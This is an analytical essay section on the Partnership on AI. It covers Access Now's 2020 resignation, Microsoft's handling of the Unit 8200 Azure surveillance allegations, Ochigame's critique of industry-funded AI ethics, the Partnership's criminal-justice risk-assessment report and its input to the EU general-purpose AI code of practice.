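### Company dominance and Access Now's resignation

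Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership in 2019. In its announcement, it said it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", and that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding safeguards. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on technologies incompatible with human rights, such as facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and saw that the Partnership would not support one.

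That last disagreement might have ended the membership even if the companies had been entirely fair. Microsoft and Amazon were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, according to VentureBeat, and a group that seeks common ground between sellers and abolitionists is unlikely to endorse abolition. The Partnership had published an educational guide to the technology but took no position on its use. Terah Lyons, then its executive director, told VentureBeat that the group decided case by case where it could have the most impact. That may be how the staff chose, but staying neutral also suited the companies that sold the technology.

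The letter gives no example of a company overruling anyone. Outsiders had a good deal of formal protection. More than half of the members were non-profit groups, the bylaws required equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, and each of the first working groups had one chair from each side, as Lyons told Congress in 2018.

Lyons also told Congress that civil society groups faced "unique challenges" in taking part, because the work was often voluntary, and that the Partnership was developing a programme to support them. This suggests their role could shrink without anyone breaking a rule, because a small charity would find it much harder than Microsoft to pay for a researcher to spend a year in a working group.

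The best reply to the complaint is that outside groups get access to the companies that build AI, which they would struggle to get alone. Charlotte Stanton of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, made this case in *Joining the Partnership on AI* (2019) when Carnegie joined. Stanton argued that safety standards need technical experts, civil society and governments to cooperate, and that journalists and social media platforms must also cooperate to defend trust in real video and audio. Carnegie was still a Partner in 2025, but Access Now decided after a year with the same access that its effort would do more good elsewhere.

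Other civil society groups are also no longer members. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020, but none is on the Partnership on AI's 2025 list. The list does not include reasons, and a membership can lapse because of a budget cut or a change of staff, so their absence is not evidence of a protest. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the free-expression group Article 19 and the research group AI Now Institute were still listed as Partners.

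### Advice that nobody has to follow

Lyons replied to Access Now that changing an industry takes time and that, after two years of programme work, the Partnership had only laid the foundations. She did not claim that it could compel companies to act. She saw early results in some "incremental choices" by corporate members, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. She also said that the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but would not name the organisations that had taken part.

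This is weak evidence, since the contest did not commit Microsoft to anything and nobody can verify a change at an unnamed company. Microsoft did announce a temporary halt to facial recognition sales to US police in June 2020, but this was during the largest protests in US history, and the Partnership had not asked for a halt.

A few years later, a much graver case tested what the human rights tenet was worth without anyone to enforce it.

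### Microsoft's cloud and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published an investigation into Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, reported that the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a plan to give the unit a separate area in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit then built a system that recorded Palestinians' mobile phone calls in the West Bank and Gaza, millions of them a day, and kept the audio.

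Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military once, after employees and the public raised concerns. Microsoft (2025) said in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people, or that the defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. The Guardian's allegations were more precise, and Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine them.

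| Date | Microsoft's action | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Reports no evidence of harm or of a breach of its terms | Press reports and complaints from employees |
| 15 August 2025 | Opens a formal review led by an outside law firm | The Guardian's investigation of 6 August |
| 25 September 2025 | Disables some cloud storage and AI services | The review finds evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report |
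| June 2026 | Announces stricter human rights checks on security contracts | The outside inquiry ends |

Brad Smith, now Microsoft's president, explained the September decision to staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He said the evidence concerned the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, and had not opened the customer's files. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

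The human rights tenet covers only AI, so one could argue that renting out storage falls outside it. Smith's mention of AI services weakens that defence. The OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, also treats the case as one of AI causing harm, though it only summarises the Guardian's reporting. Horvitz's 2022 slides are more awkward for the company because they list "arbitrary interference with privacy" among the threats to human rights that make a use of AI sensitive under Microsoft's internal rules. If Davies and Abraham are right about the dates, the unit already had Nadella's support by then.

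How far Microsoft broke the tenet depends on what "opposing" means. If it means refusing to supply technology for abuses, the company failed for as long as the unit ran the system on Azure with its AI services. If it means acting against an abuse once there is good evidence of one, Microsoft did so about seven weeks after the Guardian's report, which somewhat damaged its relations with a government customer. But the action was limited, and Amnesty International noted that Microsoft still supplied other products to the Israeli defence ministry, including for security and military purposes.

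Journalists did most to prompt the decision, as Smith acknowledged when he thanked the Guardian. Employees had also pressed the company for months, and a dozen were fired or arrested after protests, according to an Associated Press report carried by The New Arab. Microsoft itself cited its terms of service and a principle against mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the company had held that principle for more than two decades, which would make the principle older than the Partnership.

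The Partnership played no visible part in the case. Neither of Microsoft's statements mentions the Partnership or its tenets, and the Partnership's 2025 annual report does not mention the case. Natasha Crampton represents Microsoft on the board, so private conversations are possible, but there is no sign of any.

A body with powers to investigate might not have found the surveillance any sooner, because it too would have needed someone to tell it what was in the unit's files. But it could have taken complaints from employees and journalists, and questioned the reassuring review of May 2025, which Microsoft had commissioned. It could also have looked into the unit's plan to move its data to Amazon's cloud, which intelligence sources described to the Guardian, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon, also a founding company, had endorsed the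 same tenet and did not respond to the newspaper. If the move went ahead, Microsoft's withdrawal gave Amazon the business.

Microsoft's later reforms were also internal. The Hebrew article *After the Storm over the IDF and 8200* (Adelson, 2026) reported tougher checks on contracts with security bodies worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns. Another Hebrew report, *Over the IDF Surveillance Storm* (Fialkov, 2026), linked the changes to the end of the outside inquiry.

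### Ochigame's argument about delaying law

Rodrigo Ochigame made the most detailed case that bodies like the Partnership hold back regulation. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics under Joichi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, which was a member of the Partnership. Ito resigned in 2019 over his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

In The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Ochigame argued that a government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments such as tests for bias, or restrict or ban it. Technology companies can accept voluntary principles and mild technical rules. By paying for research on "ethical AI", they keep the discussion on those options and away from bans.

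Some of the evidence is about Microsoft. Four US cities passed bans on facial recognition in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws, most notably in Washington state. Ochigame also interviewed Cynthia Dwork, the lead author of an influential early paper on algorithmic fairness, written at Microsoft. According to Ochigame, she said managers had encouraged the work because the company was developing an advertising system and wanted to offer a service "free of regulatory problems". Microsoft declined to comment. Neither example involves the Partnership, and the lobbying shows that Microsoft could press for milder laws without it.

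The evidence about the Partnership concerns S.B. 10, a California bill that would abolish cash bail and expand the use of risk-assessment tools, which are statistical programs that estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on the bill, saying there was "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame's group had concluded that courts should not use the tools at all. In internal emails, members of the group complained that the draft treated the tools' unfairness as a technical fault that better data could fix, and that the names of MIT and the ACLU made the industry look respectable. One wrote that no non-profit organisation had "any power" in the Partnership.

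That was too strong, since the ACLU had a representative on the board. But the complaint had some basis, because company directors seem to have outnumbered outsiders for at least part of that year.

Ito agreed with his researchers, at least in private. "They water down stuff we try to say", he told a hedge fund manager who had suggested a self-regulatory body for social media. Ochigame also describes a meeting in January 2019 where Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, Horvitz's original co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". In an email before the meeting, Ito wrote that Suleyman had meant the Partnership to be much more substantive. Neither man responded to Ochigame's requests for comment. The Media Lab did not take its researchers' advice to quit, and it was still a Partner in 2025.

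The emails are good evidence that people inside a member organisation thought the Partnership was softening their views, but weaker evidence of a corporate strategy. Ochigame quotes no message in which a company asked for softer wording, and a text meant to suit dozens of organisations would probably be bland even if no company interfered.

Scholars have made similar arguments about industry money in general. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), accused companies of "ethics washing" by funding academic research to create an illusion of action and stall real regulation. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and urged universities to debate what conditions to attach to such funding. Phan,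 Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted Ochigame's article in their scholarly collection *Economies of Virtue*.

This criticism affects which of the Partnership's members can be counted as independent. Ochigame reported that Microsoft had helped to fund the AI Now Institute and had given the Data & Society Research Institute its first grant. Both were on the 2025 list of Partners. A research group can accept a grant without obeying the funder, but sorting members into companies and non-profits does not show these ties.

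To show that the Partnership delayed legislation, a critic would need an example of a law that legislators dropped or weakened because of it. Ochigame does not give one. Membership also did not stop groups from campaigning for strict laws. VentureBeat reported that the ACLU, Amnesty and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which it counted as members at the time, all led or supported bans on facial recognition.

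The Partnership's leaders did not present it as a substitute for law either. Horvitz told Xconomy in 2016 that its research might help regulators see where regulation was appropriate. In her 2018 testimony, Lyons neither requested nor opposed binding rules. That is consistent with her promise not to lobby, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have had no reason to object.

### The report on risk-assessment tools

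The Partnership's work on S.B. 10 grew into its first major research report, *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published in April 2019. About 30 to 40 Partners contributed suggestions or text. The report set ten minimum requirements, including measuring and reducing bias, making predictions easy to interpret, and opening the tools' designs and training data to outside criticism.

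The final report's conclusions were tougher than Ochigame's account of the draft suggests. In the introduction, the Partnership on AI wrote that an "overwhelming majority" of the experts it consulted thought the tools were not ready to help decide whom to detain without an individual hearing. It also urged legislators to compare the tools with other possible reforms whenever they could, as well as with the existing system. This partly answers the complaint that the Partnership saw only a technical problem, because a tool can be less biased than a judge and still be worse than another change to the bail system.

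Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, told VentureBeat that no available tool met all the requirements. Peter Eckersley, who helped to convene the experts, later wrote on a web page named after the report that most tools failed most of the requirements. The experts could not agree on whether such tools might ever be good enough, so the Partnership's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards* (2019), presented the list as requirements for "responsible deployment". Ochigame's colleagues did not want the tools deployed at all.

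The report is a weak example of staff defying the companies that paid them, though defenders of the Partnership often find it useful. Ochigame pointed out that none of the major companies in the Partnership sold risk-assessment tools for pretrial decisions, so the criticism did Microsoft no harm. The report did not assess how any particular jurisdiction used the tools, and Xiang would not say which organisations had contributed. Even Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy and leading supporter of the tools, agreed with the report's principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). The Partnership showed more independence in 2025, when it published unflattering details about Microsoft's Phi-3 model.

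### The EU code of practice

The Partnership's work in Europe is a better answer to the charge that voluntary advice holds back law. The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code, which independent experts wrote, as a voluntary tool to help companies meet those duties. Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the law, but Andrews explains in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that those that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove their compliance in another way.

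Nearly 1,000 stakeholders helped develop the EU AI Act's Code of Practice. According to the Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, the Partnership contributed to all four working groups and commented in writing on several drafts, using its earlier work on documenting AI systems and releasing models safely. The Partnership says the final code reflected most of its recommendations, but this is its own estimate. With so many participants asking for similar things, nobody can say how different the code would have been without the Partnership.

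The Partnership's requests are evidence against the charge that it was trying to keep regulators away. It welcomed the requirement for outside experts to evaluate some of the most powerful models, and wanted more detailed rules on this, including legal protection for the evaluators. It also wanted more guidance on what companies should tell the public, since the code requires them to give information mainly to regulators and to businesses that build on their models. These measures would burden Microsoft and the other companies that fund the Partnership, if only slightly.

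Ochigame's argument still holds, though in a narrower form. Documentation and evaluation are technical requirements, and Ochigame had argued that big companies may prefer such rules to having none, because they can afford the specialists needed to comply. The EU code is good evidence that the Partnership will help to write moderate regulation. Supporting a ban on something its founders sell would be stronger evidence of independence, but the Partnership took no position when Access Now asked for a ban on facial recognition.
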